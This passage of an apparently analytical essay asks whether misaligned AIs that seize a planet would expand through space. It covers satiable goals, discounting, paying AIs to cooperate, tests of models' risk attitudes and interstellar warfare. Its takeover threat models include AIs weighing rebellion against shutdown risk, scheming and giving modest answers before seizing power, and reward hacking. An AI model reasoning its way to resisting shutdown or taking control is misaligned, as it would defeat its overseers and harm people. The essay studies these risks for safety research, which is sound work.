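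An AI takeover may undo much of this selection. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's thesis, agrees that natural selection, cultural evolution and the danger of self-destruction all shape the values of a civilization that reaches space. But if many civilizations lose control to misaligned AIs, he expects those AIs' values to be spread much more evenly across all possible values. A misaligned AI's goals may reflect little of the competition that shaped its makers. Selection for expansion would then have to start again from whatever goals the AI had.

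### How strong the selection is

Buhler thinks it is trivially true that some selection of this kind exists, and few people dispute it. He is much less certain that the effect is large enough to matter, and most of the criticism is about its size.

One commenter guessed that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The commenter noted that people trying to control advanced AI seem somewhat, but not drastically, more power-hungry than average. Strong selection would need many different agents competing for a long time, with the successful ones gaining influence. Buhler replied that the relevant competition has hardly begun, because nobody is colonizing space yet. He imagined an AI that helps both reckless and cautious expanders in proportion to their numbers. If the two groups raced, he expected the reckless one to win for the same reason that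 a company focused only on building powerful AI would tend to beat one that also worked on safety.

His answer depends on the AI allowing the contest. In this scenario, a single misaligned AI has already defeated its rivals and has no reason to help reckless expanders. Any such expanders would have to arise among its own probes or successors.

Another commenter thought the crux was speed. If engines powered by something like small black holes let every civilization travel at almost the speed of light, a mild desire to expand would be nearly as effective as a fierce one. Buhler called this a very good point, and it seems right for competition between separate civilizations. If one travels at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light and its neighbour at 99.99 per cent, and they start a billion light years apart, the difference in speed shifts their border by less than a quarter of a million light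 years. But if two lineages of the same civilization expanded in the same direction at those speeds, the faster would get about 900,000 light years ahead in a billion years, and could settle many galaxies before the other arrived. A shared speed limit therefore slows selection within a civilization but doesn't stop it.

The number of stops colonists make matters at least as much. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so they go through many generations and evolution has time to act. Colonists who cross long distances in one journey go through few generations and use limited resources, so internal competition might push them towards different strategies.

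The difference is enormous. If a lineage multiplies faster than its competitors by a fraction *s* in every generation, its size relative to theirs grows over *n* generations by a factor of

(1 + s)^n

With journeys of 100 light years and 10-year stops, as in the earlier example, a billion years allows about 8 million generations. A lineage that began as one colonist in a million would then take over almost completely with an advantage of only one part in 100,000 per generation. With journeys of a million light years, there are only about 900 generations, and even a 1 per cent advantage would leave the same lineage with less than 1 per cent of the population.

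Long journeys also make delays matter less. In the earlier example, stopping for 50 years instead of 10 left a lineage 200 million light years behind. If each journey covers a million light years, the same delay at each stop leaves it only about 32,000 light years behind, less than the width of the Milky Way. A satisfied AI that wanted to limit this kind of competition could therefore send probes directly to distant galaxies and forbid them to launch more probes, though it would have to be sure that they obeyed.

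Even strong selection can produce very different winners. Evolution on Earth has put every species under pressure to reproduce, yet oaks, octopuses and bacteria have little in common. Human cultures have competed for thousands of years without converging on one set of values. Expansion through space might favour agents that spread quickly and have almost no effect on their other aims, which could differ greatly between civilizations.

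Buhler thinks the best reason to expect weak selection is that agents with other aims could colonize first, to avoid falling behind, and act on those aims later. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with arguing that agents who want to create happy lives would expand almost as fast as "Locusts", Shulman's name for agents that care only about spreading as fast as possible. Buhler finds the argument thought-provoking but far from conclusive. If it holds for agents who want to create happy lives, it may also hold for a satiable AI that expands to defend itself, but only while the AI thinks more territory makes it safer.

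## The view that other goals compete almost as well

Shulman set out his argument in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations, the Locusts and the "Eudaimonians", that begin spreading at about the same time through an otherwise uninhabited universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. They could race at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then use resources to create happiness.

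### Expanding first and enjoying later

A Eudaimonian probe needs the same engines, fuel, shielding and factories as a Locust probe, and the same kind of AI to run them. It differs only in carrying instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman thought that the AI, its star maps and its technical knowledge might fill many exabytes, and that the extra instructions might add a billionth to this. A billionth of an exabyte is one gigabyte, enough to hold roughly a thousand books. The instructions could be even shorter if they only required the probe to obey later orders sent behind the front.

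Memory is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman supposed that the instructions might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at nearly the speed of light. Meteorite impacts, exploding stars and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference to who arrived first.

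The reachable universe is too small for this gap to decide the race. Even at its edge, the Locusts would be less than a fiftieth of a light year ahead. The gap would matter only over much longer distances. After a trillion trillion light years, for example, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead, and they could surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything else.

The argument depends on the instructions being almost the only difference between expansions with different goals. It is weaker for goals that require caution, such as avoiding suffering, because the caution may slow an expansion by far more than a trillionth.

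Locusts might also waste enormous resources on tiny gains. Shulman imagines them turning whole solar systems into rocket fuel for a minute chance of catching up with the front. They might also dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and transmitters that helped the leading colonists travel a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would copy the more useful of these projects early on, when each new colony could found many others. As the reachable universe filled up and new colonies had fewer places left to send probes, the Eudaimonians could cut back. They would have no reason to use up the last galaxies they settled.

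Hanson agreed in a comment on the post, provided that the patient civilization controls a large share of the front at the start, competes as aggressively as everyone else, and uses a star for its own purposes only once that star is too far behind the front to help. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

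An AI that controls Earth easily meets Hanson's condition about the starting share, at least against rivals from its own planet, because it would start with all of Earth's resources and no opponent. *Space races* finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely.

### Copying a rival's strategy

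The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general form of the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers people competing with misaligned AI systems. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

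The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. This objection matters much less when a superintelligent AI is doing the copying.

Dai's other worry applies more directly to a satisfied AI. Christiano had accepted that people who care less about the distant future than their competitors will get a smaller share of it, but he expected this to be a one-time disadvantage. Dai replied that even a one-time disadvantage could lose much of what the universe has to offer. A satisfied AI cares very little about most of the distant future, since it has no use for most galaxies. Its disadvantage would be one-time only if this indifference didn't also slow it down at every stop.

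Buhler calls the version about space the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". He thinks it applies to some values much better than others. An agent that objected to "space pollution", for example, could not colonize first and avoid the pollution later. The same is true of an AI that wants distant regions left alone.

### Why a satisfied AI needs a reason to copy

These arguments show that an AI with modest goals could match an expansionist, but not that it would want to. The Eudaimonians have an obvious reason to race, because every extra galaxy means more happy people, but a satisfied AI needs a different reason.

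Two possible reasons to expand came up in the comments on Shulman's post. Shulman thought that colonies within the galaxy could send material home on slow orbits over many millions of years. A shipment with the mass of Jupiter might burn only a moderate fraction of its mass as fuel. Another commenter doubted that distant colonies would ever send back much material and thought they would more plausibly serve as a buffer against alien colonization. A satisfied AI would soon have enough material, so fear of rivals is the stronger reason.

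The two claims about satisfied AIs are in tension. If the behaviour claim holds widely, it weakens the goals claim, by an amount that depends on how far the frightened AIs expand.

Let *e* be the fraction of AIs that have expansionist goals, and *p* the fraction of satiable AIs that expand for defence. Let *k* be the territory of a defensive expander as a fraction of an expansionist's territory. Expansionists then hold

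e / (e + (1 − e) × p × k)

of all the territory. In the earlier example of 100 victorious AIs, *k* was about 0.97, because the defensive expanders travelled almost as fast as the expansionists and never stopped.

But a satisfied AI may want only a buffer. If expansionists spread 500 million light years in every direction and defensive expanders stop after 100 million, *k* is one fifth cubed, or 0.008. If one AI in ten is expansionist, as before, expansionists hold 93 per cent of the territory even if every satiable AI expands defensively. Fear weakens the goals claim only if it keeps these AIs expanding until they meet another civilization. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which would spend the universe's resources on defence, would keep expanding. An AI that gained very little protection from expanding beyond its first galaxy would probably stop early.

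Fear of expansionists might also limit itself. For illustration, suppose that a satiable AI is sure to meet another civilization, and that only expansionists would attack it. In the inequality for defensive expansion, *q* then equals *s*, the share of expanding civilizations that have expansionist goals. The AI should expand only if

s > (c + r) / (L₀ − Lₓ)

If the cost and risk of expanding add up to 0.03, and territory lowers the chance of losing by 0.3, expanding is worthwhile only when *s* is above 10 per cent. Suppose one AI in twenty is expansionist. If every satiable AI expanded, *s* would be only 5 per cent, so none of them would have good reason to expand. If they all stayed at home, *s* would be 100 per cent, and they should all have expanded. In equilibrium, just under half of the satiable AIs expand, and expansionists make up 10 per cent of the expanding civilizations.

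In this example, the danger of expanding sets a minimum for the expansionists' share. If cost and risk added up to 0.15 instead, their share could not fall below half, however rare expansionist goals were initially. The minimum would be lower if frightened satiable AIs sometimes attacked too, because satiable AIs would then have more to fear and more of them would expand.

### Where two civilizations would meet

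A satiable AI that does keep expanding might still be slower than an expansionist, or leave later. The territory it would lose to a distant rival is easy to calculate. Suppose two civilizations begin a distance *D* apart and stop when they meet. The first expands at speed v₁. The second expands at v₂ and leaves *d* years later. If we ignore the growth of space, the border lies at a distance of

v₁ × (D + v₂ × d) / (v₁ + v₂)

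from the first civilization's home. With *D* at a billion light years and speeds of 0.500 and 0.495 of the speed of light, the border lies 502.5 million light years from the faster civilization. The table gives the results for other handicaps when the first civilization expands at half the speed of light.

| Handicap of the second civilization | How far the border moves towards its home |
|---|---|
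| A trillionth slower | 2.4 billion kilometres |
| 1 per cent slower | 2.5 million light years |
| 10 per cent slower | 26 million light years |
| Half as fast | 167 million light years |
| Leaves a million years later | 250,000 light years |
| Leaves 100 million years later | 25 million light years |

Shulman's figure of one trillionth would move the border between two civilizations by less than the distance from the Sun to Uranus. Even a civilization that expanded at half its neighbour's speed would get a third of the distance between them.

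An AI that delays expansion can also make up the lost ground by using the time to build faster probes. If its probes travel at half the speed of light, waiting a million years to make them 0.1 per cent faster leaves the border in the example almost exactly where it was. If the neighbour starts more than a billion light years away, waiting gains the AI territory. *Space races* similarly finds that it is effective to expand slowly nearby and use the resources gained there to expand quickly further out.

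The calculation depends on both civilizations stopping when they meet. If the expansionist can keep expanding into occupied territory, the position of the first border hardly matters. The calculation also doesn't apply to lineages from the same planet that race along a shared front.

### Opponents who like the race

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail in important ways. Suppose that burning a galaxy would make a civilization's probes 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximizer and a Eudaimonian would both hate to lose the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn any. Carlsmith points out that no such agreement is possible with Locusts, because they don't want the galaxy for anything else. The Locusts' rivals have to burn galaxies too or fall behind.

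It is unclear how much speed a galaxy could buy. The energy needed to bring a mass *m* to a speed *v*, written as a fraction of the speed of light *c*, is

mc² × (1/√(1 − v²) − 1)

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and adds less than 1 per cent to the speed. Going on to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and adds less than 0.1 per cent. Faster craft also need more shielding, and it is hard to use up a star's energy quickly. Locusts might instead spend their resources on more craft, to win a fight for each newly settled system, but nobody knows whether this would work.

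Burning galaxies would also harm a satisfied AI much less than it would harm the Eudaimonians. The Eudaimonians want galaxies full of happy people, so if they burned galaxies to match the Locusts' speed, they would lose most of what they wanted. A satisfied AI has no use for distant galaxies and could burn them as freely as a Locust would. This follows from the definition of a satiable goal, though Carlsmith doesn't discuss the case.

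A satisfied AI would be more exposed in an arms race. Two frightened civilizations might agree to limit their weapons, but Carlsmith imagines Locusts that love building weapons, and these would refuse. The AI would have to keep arming for as long as its neighbour did, unless a small defence could hold off a large attack. It might still agree on a border with them, since Locusts, like any other insatiable neighbour, have reason to avoid a war that would lose them space.

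### Scruples, caution and faithful copies

Carlsmith lists several other ways an agent's goals could hold it back. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy a strategy that requires those things. Agents that reflect less might win because they don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake.

Some of these disadvantages would affect a satisfied AI more than others. One that has seized control of Earth probably has few scruples about deception or force. But it has to be more careful than an expansionist, partly to make sure that its probes keep its goals. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't mind if their descendants' goals drift save the resources that others use to prevent it. Shulman expects preventing drift to take few resources, because computers can detect and correct copying errors far better than living things can.

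Another of Carlsmith's examples is an agent that has to protect frail biological humans, who are an easy target for its enemies. An AI that cares about one particular star system has a similar weakness, because it loses everything if it loses its home, while an expansionist can abandon any star and carry on elsewhere. In a confrontation, an agent with little to lose can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets its way. An AI with a home to protect may be unable to make that threat convincingly, though threatening to ruin its own galaxy might still be its best response.

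Carlsmith concedes that his Locusts example is slightly unfair, since he can search all possible goals for one that beats whichever goals he is considering, while the process that produces real competitors may never produce that goal. Competitiveness may also have no single ranking. As he notes, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. An agent that wins a race to empty galaxies might therefore lose to a slower one that fortifies what it takes. However, the more civilizations there are within reach, the more likely it is that at least one has goals that give it an advantage.

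Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing agents like Locusts from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. He warns that this could itself be dangerous, because whoever had that much control might misuse it. An AI that rules its planet could prevent such agents from arising at home, but not among aliens. When an audience member raised this problem, Carlsmith agreed that a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to fully grown power-seeking aliens, or would have to waste resources on an arms race with them. He doubted this would happen, because he thinks life is probably so rare that no aliens are within reach.

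### A rough estimate of the loss

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them easily, because an attacker has to send its forces so far. Locusts could then take little from anyone who was already there. The commenter therefore estimated that leaving Locusts completely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. This amounts to assuming that they destroy nearly everything of value if defence is difficult and almost nothing if it is easy.

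The commenter still wanted serious measures against Locusts if defence turned out to be difficult, or if nobody yet knew whether it was. The estimate leaves out two dangers that the commenter considered comparable. Even an agent with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. A race to launch probes might also penalize anyone who wanted to think first or to put safeguards in place. The 80 per cent figure is a personal judgement, and the commenter gave only a short sketch of the reasoning when others asked for it.

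The estimate measures how much of a good future Locusts would destroy, so it doesn't apply directly to a satisfied AI. If defence is easy, the AI can protect its home with a small territory and has little reason to expand further. Expansionists could then take almost all the remaining space, though the AI would lose nothing it cared about. If defence is difficult, the AI has a much stronger reason to keep expanding, and such AIs would hold more of the universe, at least until somebody attacked them.

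## Which goals are satiable, and whether AI systems would have them

Limited resources can satisfy several kinds of goal. Even when the aliens are equally dangerous, the case for defensive expansion holds for only some of these goals, depending on how the AI treats time and uncertainty.

### Five kinds of satiable goal

Suppose five AIs have each taken over a planet like Earth, and each wants to run only its own star system.

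| What the AI wants | Would an invasion in a billion years matter to it? |
|---|---|
| To keep the system for ever | Yes |
| To keep it for a fixed time | Only if the time is not yet up |
| To keep it, with each year counting less than the one before | Hardly at all |
| Any plan that is good enough at keeping it | Only if staying at home is not good enough |
| To make success as certain as possible | Yes, if the goal could still fail by then |

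A satiable goal can become insatiable if an AI wants to achieve it for ever. An AI that wants its system to run for ever values the billionth year as much as the next one. The machine described earlier could power such a system for about 740 billion years, so an AI that lost the system after one billion would miss more than 99.8 per cent of the years it could have had. Even without aliens, the AI may have a reason to expand, because fuel from a second star would keep the system running for hundreds of billions of years more.

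Some wants that look trivial depend on the far future. Redwood Research mentions an AI that wants its developers to permanently store its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Storage costs very little, so developers could easily agree. But an AI that took "permanently" literally would still care who controlled the storage site in a billion years.

If an AI wants to keep its system for a fixed time, its loss to a rival depends on when the rival arrives. An AI that wants its system for a billion years loses 80 per cent of what it wanted if a rival takes the system after 200 million years, and nothing if the rival arrives after two billion. Many goals that training might produce cover far shorter periods. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task has all it wants once the score is in. An AI that always wants another high score is closer to one whose goal has no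 end date.

### Discounting

An AI discounts the future if it gives later events less weight. If the weight falls by a fixed fraction δ each year, an event *t* years away has a weight of about

e^(−δt)

At a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year, an event a century away keeps 99.9 per cent of its weight. But an event 200 million years away, at the early end of Hanson and colleagues' typical range for a first meeting, has a weight of e^(−2,000), or roughly 10^(−869), which is too small for any plausible danger to make up for.

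This AI would still defend itself against a rival it could see coming, but very late. A loss *t* years from now destroys a fraction e^(−δt) of its goal, so the left side of the inequality for defensive expansion is multiplied by that factor. For illustration, suppose a hostile front is certain to arrive, territory lowers the AI's chance of losing by 0.3, and cost and risk add up to 0.001. If δ is 0.001 per cent a year, expansion becomes worthwhile only when the front is about 570,000 years away. If both sides travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they meet about 280,000 light years from the AI's home. By then the AI could have settled the Milky Way but not Andromeda.

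The result depends on the shape of the discounting. Psychologists often find that people's discounting is closer to a weight of 1/(1 + δt), which falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. At the same starting rate, an event 200 million years away would keep a weight of about one in 2,000. An AI with several wants may also discount only some of them. If a thousandth of its satisfaction depended on the undiscounted distant future, that thousandth would determine whether it prepared for aliens. With a 1 per cent chance of a hostile arrival, protection would be worth three millionths of its total satisfaction, and it should expand only if the resources used and the risks taken would together reduce its satisfaction by less than that.

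### Good enough, or as certain as possible

An AI that accepts any good-enough plan may be able to stay at home. Suppose it wants at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping its system. If the chance of a hostile arrival is 1 per cent and the AI would then lose 40 per cent of the time, its chance of success at home is 99.6 per cent, so it can stay there. If the chance of an arrival is 20 per cent, its chance of success falls to 92 per cent and it has to do something. In the earlier example, where each tenfold increase in stars halved the chance of losing, ten stars would raise its chance of success to 96 per cent, and it would have no reason to take an eleventh.

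An AI that accepts good-enough outcomes might still expand, because settling a galaxy could also be good enough, or it might give the job to a helper that tries without limit to make success more certain. We can therefore infer that such an AI doesn't need to expand much, but we can't rule out that it will.

An AI that wants to be as certain as possible of success always has a reason to do more, even if its goal has an upper limit. If its satisfaction is 1 when the goal succeeds and 0 when it fails, its expected satisfaction is the probability of success, so a 99.9999 per cent chance is always worse than a 99.99999 per cent chance. The AI that made 32 paperclips and then used more and more resources to check them was of this kind.

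Forethought's formula for risk-averse AIs shows how a full stomach can make an agent more anxious about security. Let *p* be the agent's chance of losing everything. Its expected satisfaction is then

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−αw))

With α at 0.01 and a wealth of $2,000, all the further wealth in the universe could add only about two billionths to this. Lowering *p* by three billionths would add more. So once the agent is rich by its own standards, it cares almost entirely about not being ruined. For the same reason, it would be wary of sending out its own probes, since if expansion raised *p* by three billionths, no amount of further wealth could offset the loss.

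Forethought considers whether this anxiety would lead a risk-averse AI to seize power on Earth so that it could prevent catastrophes. It argues that such an AI gains almost as much from softening a catastrophe as from preventing it. The AI would therefore prefer a high chance of a modest payment, which it could use to promote its goal a little in the near term, to a lower chance of complete safety.

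Whether a satisfied AI could soften an alien conquest in the same way depends on whether later events can undo its satisfaction. If it wants a certain number of paperclips to have been made at some time, its goal stays met even if aliens later melt them, so it can guard against conquest by making them early. But an AI that wants the paperclips to go on existing will still have to protect them, however early it makes them. The argument for defensive expansion is therefore strong only for AIs that want to keep something indefinitely or that seek ever more certainty about a goal that can still fail.

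### Human wants and machine wants

People are the only well-known examples of minds with satiable wants. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) compare ways to divide the resources of an extremely rich future between humans and digital minds that benefit far more from them. They suggest that if humans got only 0.01 per cent, the outcome might still be at least 90 per cent as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as if humans got everything. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. The utilitarian view never levels off, and Bostrom and Shulman note that it also does not discount for time or distance. People hold both views, so an AI that picked up its values from human writing could end up with either.

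Bostrom calls goals of the first sort "resource-satiable", but does not claim that misaligned AIs would have them. He considers what would follow if alignment failures tended to produce resource-hungry AIs, or if they all produced the same goal, but does not settle which is more likely.

Redwood Research thinks training could plausibly produce, by accident, wants that are easy to satisfy. Its leading candidate is a drive to get high scores, because training rewards whatever gets them, and it says that existing models show signs of such drives. It also lists wants that developers could not easily satisfy. An AI might want influence over the version of itself that does the most important work, or want rewards only because they lead to long-term power. It might also care about things far away or in the distant future, which developers cannot control. Only this last kind of want would make aliens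 matter to the AI.

Others would deliberately give AIs satiable goals. Forethought proposes training AIs on gambles with real payments and rewarding them for choosing what its formula recommends. It thinks this is easier than giving an AI exactly the right goal, because the AI could end up wanting paperclips, staples or pens, so long as extra resources soon stop mattering to it.

Developers sometimes score behaviour wrongly, so that training rewards cheating. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the model a fairly harmless motive beforehand that fits with cheating. Faulty scores would then strengthen this motive instead of a dangerous one, as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. Developers could then satisfy the motive when the model is in use.

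A designer who chose an AI's goal could also choose how steeply that goal discounts the future. One commenter suggested an AI that wants a tungsten cube to sit on a particular desk, with each year counting about 21 per cent less than the one before, so that half of all the satisfaction it could ever get would come in the first three years. Such an AI might go wrong in other ways, but it would not fortify galaxies to protect the cube.

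Forethought's examples also use an AI that discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a dollar due in a thousand years is worth less than 10⁻⁴¹ of a dollar today. But an agent may discount payments only because it could invest the money in the meantime, in which case the discounting would not reduce its concern for the distant future.

### Which AIs would end up in charge

The AIs that take over a planet may not be typical of the AIs that people build, because AIs that are easily satisfied could be paid to cooperate instead. Forethought imagines an AI that thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that its developers have a 51 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. If its preferences follow the formula with α = 0.01, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, even though a successful rebellion would win it the universe. As a wage,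 that is about ten cents a day. With α 10,000 times smaller, it would need about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for the work of a superintelligence. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would need about 98 per cent of the universe.

If developers made such offers, AIs with satiable goals would rebel less often than others. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs are satiable, and that 10 per cent of these attempt a takeover, compared with 60 per cent of the insatiable ones. If attempts by both kinds succeed equally often, only one successful AI in seven is satiable. These figures are invented, but any offer that tempts satiable AIs more than insatiable ones would lower the satiable share of successful AIs. If developers offered nothing, this effect would disappear, because a satiable AI would have little to lose by rebelling. Forethought accepts that its method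 would fail with an AI that was nearly certain of winning.

AIs that seize a planet would also be disproportionately patient. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a model in which an AI gains from confronting humans only if it values the future highly enough and would lose little from confrontation compared with the risk that people will shut it down. A short-sighted AI has no such incentive even when that risk is considerable. The short-sighted goals that make an AI indifferent to distant aliens therefore also make it less likely to seize a planet.

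Mixed goals are a further reason to doubt that an AI that had taken over would stay satisfied. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 per cent goals that take few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious goals. Once developers have satisfied the first group, the ambitious goals drive nearly everything the AI does, though the risk of losing what it has still makes it more careful. A takeover would have the same effect, because an AI that had secured its high scores on the first day could pursue its ambitious goals for the next billion years.

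A purely satiable AI might at least stay satiable, even though one might expect a clever AI to abandon preferences that look foolish. For example, it would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Forethought argues that such preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit them with a series of trades that each look good but together lose money. Some risk-averse agents would refuse a single bet but accept a long run of them, which gives them a reason to start gambling. An agent that follows Forethought's formula has no such reason, because it would refuse the whole run too.

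### Testing whether wants level off

Most evidence about current models concerns their attitudes to risk. Work such as *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) draws on economists' and psychologists' studies of how people gamble. Such tests can mislead about satiability, because an agent can dislike risk and still always want more.

Suppose one agent follows Forethought's formula, with α at 0.01, and another's satisfaction is the logarithm of 1 + *w*, which grows ever more slowly but without limit. Both would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. If offered a 51 per cent chance of $394 or a 50 per cent chance of $1,000, the first would choose the chance of $394, even if the larger prize were a galaxy, while the second would choose the chance of $1,000. Testers can distinguish the two only by offering large prizes, which they can rarely afford to pay.

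Forethought reports initial experiments in which language models learned risk aversion from small gambles. Across several training methods, much, but not all, of this risk aversion carried over to astronomically high stakes. This is the most direct evidence that training can make a model choose as if the value of more resources levels off. But nobody can deliver an astronomical prize, so the experiments show only how the models choose when such stakes are hypothetical.

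Redwood Research's procedure instead looks for what a model already wants. The tester takes a real task and searches for a cheap outcome that the model likes as much as a 99 per cent chance of its favourite cheap outcome. The tester then delivers whatever the model chooses, so that the model has reason to believe the offers. In an informal trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tester also showed the model a draft of the proposal. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 if it did the task well. In the other, it rejected both options. It generally denied having hidden wants, and the summary of its reasoning suggested that it thought developers would disapprove of such wants. Two attempts cannot show whether the denials were accurate.

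### Scenarios about cosmic norms

The tests closest to the subject of aliens come from the project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, which examined whether written instructions could make models defer to the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. Its researcher began with a 37-clause approximation of the principles Anthropic had published for its models. Six simulated delegates then proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented human ethical traditions, such as Kant's ethics and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A final step merged the amendments into a single document, once with 10 per cent confidence that a host exists and once with 90 per cent.

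Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the model under test had to rank three actions, each with a different priority: human welfare, reducing suffering or cosmic norms. The researcher ran most of the tests three times, with and without the documents, on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and on several open-weight models.

Without a document, few models favoured cosmic norms. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 put them first in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in 0 to 11 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 18 per cent. Claude models leaned towards human welfare and the GPT models towards reducing suffering. The table shows how much the document with 90 per cent confidence raised the share of cases in which each model put cosmic norms first.

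| Model | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 |
| OLMo 3.1 (instruct version) | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 |

Thirty scenarios run three times give 90 answers, so a rise of three points is about three answers and could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's rise is less likely to be chance, and the document with 10 per cent confidence produced a 15-point fall in that model. GPT-5.1 became less favourable to cosmic norms even with the 90 per cent version.

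Another document left out aliens and simulations, and mainly told models to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's share by 25 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 26, more than the document that discussed the host did. The researcher took this as a sign that these models were responding to the reasoning and not merely to mentions of aliens. But this document also lacked the strict priority that the others gave to preventing severe suffering, which had turned several models against cosmic norms in a scenario about trillions of suffering simulated beings.

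In long conversations about Bostrom's paper, the models mostly recommended restraint, such as not broadcasting and not expanding aggressively. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro that had the full paper disagreed about whether a civilization should be visible or hidden. The paper recommends humility towards the host, so the advice to hold back may partly reflect what the models had just read. In two group discussions, Gemini 3 Pro also insisted that a document expressed close to 90 per cent confidence in the host, although the stated figure was about 10 per cent and the other models quoted the text to correct it.

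The scenarios all measured what models said an imagined AI should put first, not whether the models' own wants level off. A few pages of instructions could move one model's answers by 32 points. An AI that had taken over a planet would have gone through much more training, and it would be choosing for itself with nobody able to correct it. If it had schemed its way to power, it would also have had a reason to give modest answers before taking over.

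### What would show more

Better evidence would come from what models do when something is at stake. Forethought suggests training a model on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and then testing it with prizes of up to $100,000. If its choices kept levelling off as prizes grew a hundredfold, that would be some reason to expect the same at larger scales. Tests could also offer to protect something the model has chosen, for a year, a decade or a century, and record how much it gives up for each.

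Telling whether a model accepts good-enough results or seeks certainty takes another kind of test. Testers could let a current model finish a task, leave it with a large unused budget, and tell it truthfully that there is a small chance of something undoing the work. A model that accepts good-enough results should stop once the chance is low, while one that seeks certainty should keep paying for checks and guards until the money runs out. On a much larger scale, seeking certainty in this way would lead an AI to surround one star with a galaxy of defences.

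Researchers could also look for a model's goals in its internal workings. To test this method, Forethought proposes paying AIs to reveal their real goals, then checking whether teams that do not know the answer can find the same goals. If they can, the method might also work on a model that has reason to lie about how much it wants. But no test can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world, so any conclusion about an AI that has taken over would still depend on how well its behaviour in small tests generalizes.

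## Whether attack or defence has the advantage across space

Both claims depend partly on how hard it is to capture a defended star system. If a small force can hold a system against a much larger one, a satisfied AI can fortify its home and stay there. If attackers usually win, the outcome depends on the size of each side's territory and the speed of its fleets. But strong defences would not limit how much empty space expansionists end up holding, because nobody could take back the galaxies they settled first.

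The most detailed recent case for defence is a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast later presented to a wider audience. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilization that uses the energy of every star in it. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would survive, and that the attacker would use up more resources than it could hope to gain. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts that defence probably has the advantage but rejects several steps in the argument.

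Carl Shulman was less sure. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, whether attack or defence would have the advantage in space, he gave reasons on both sides and ended with "I'm not going to say I know the answer." Carlsmith said in his 2025 talk that people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space warfare. Their confidence surprised him, though he added that he is no expert on the physics.

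### What an attack takes

An attacker has to send everything it uses across the distance between stars or galaxies, while the defender already has mines, factories and a power supply in place. Shulman thinks this favours the defender, because the matter an attacker can send for a given amount of energy is small compared with the matter already at the destination.

A civilization that controls a star would have enough energy to launch projectiles at nearly the speed of light in enormous numbers. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne projectile moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about twenty times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. The Sun gives off that much in less than two millionths of a second.

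A projectile only has to hit something, but a craft sent to capture territory has to slow down when it arrives. Suppose it brakes with a rocket. If *v* is its speed and *w* the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light, its mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards is

((1 + v) / (1 − v))^(1/(2w))

To stop from half the speed of light, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light must start braking with a total mass of 243 tonnes for every tonne it delivers. From 90 per cent of the speed of light, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes. The attacker also has to accelerate all of this fuel to cruising speed.

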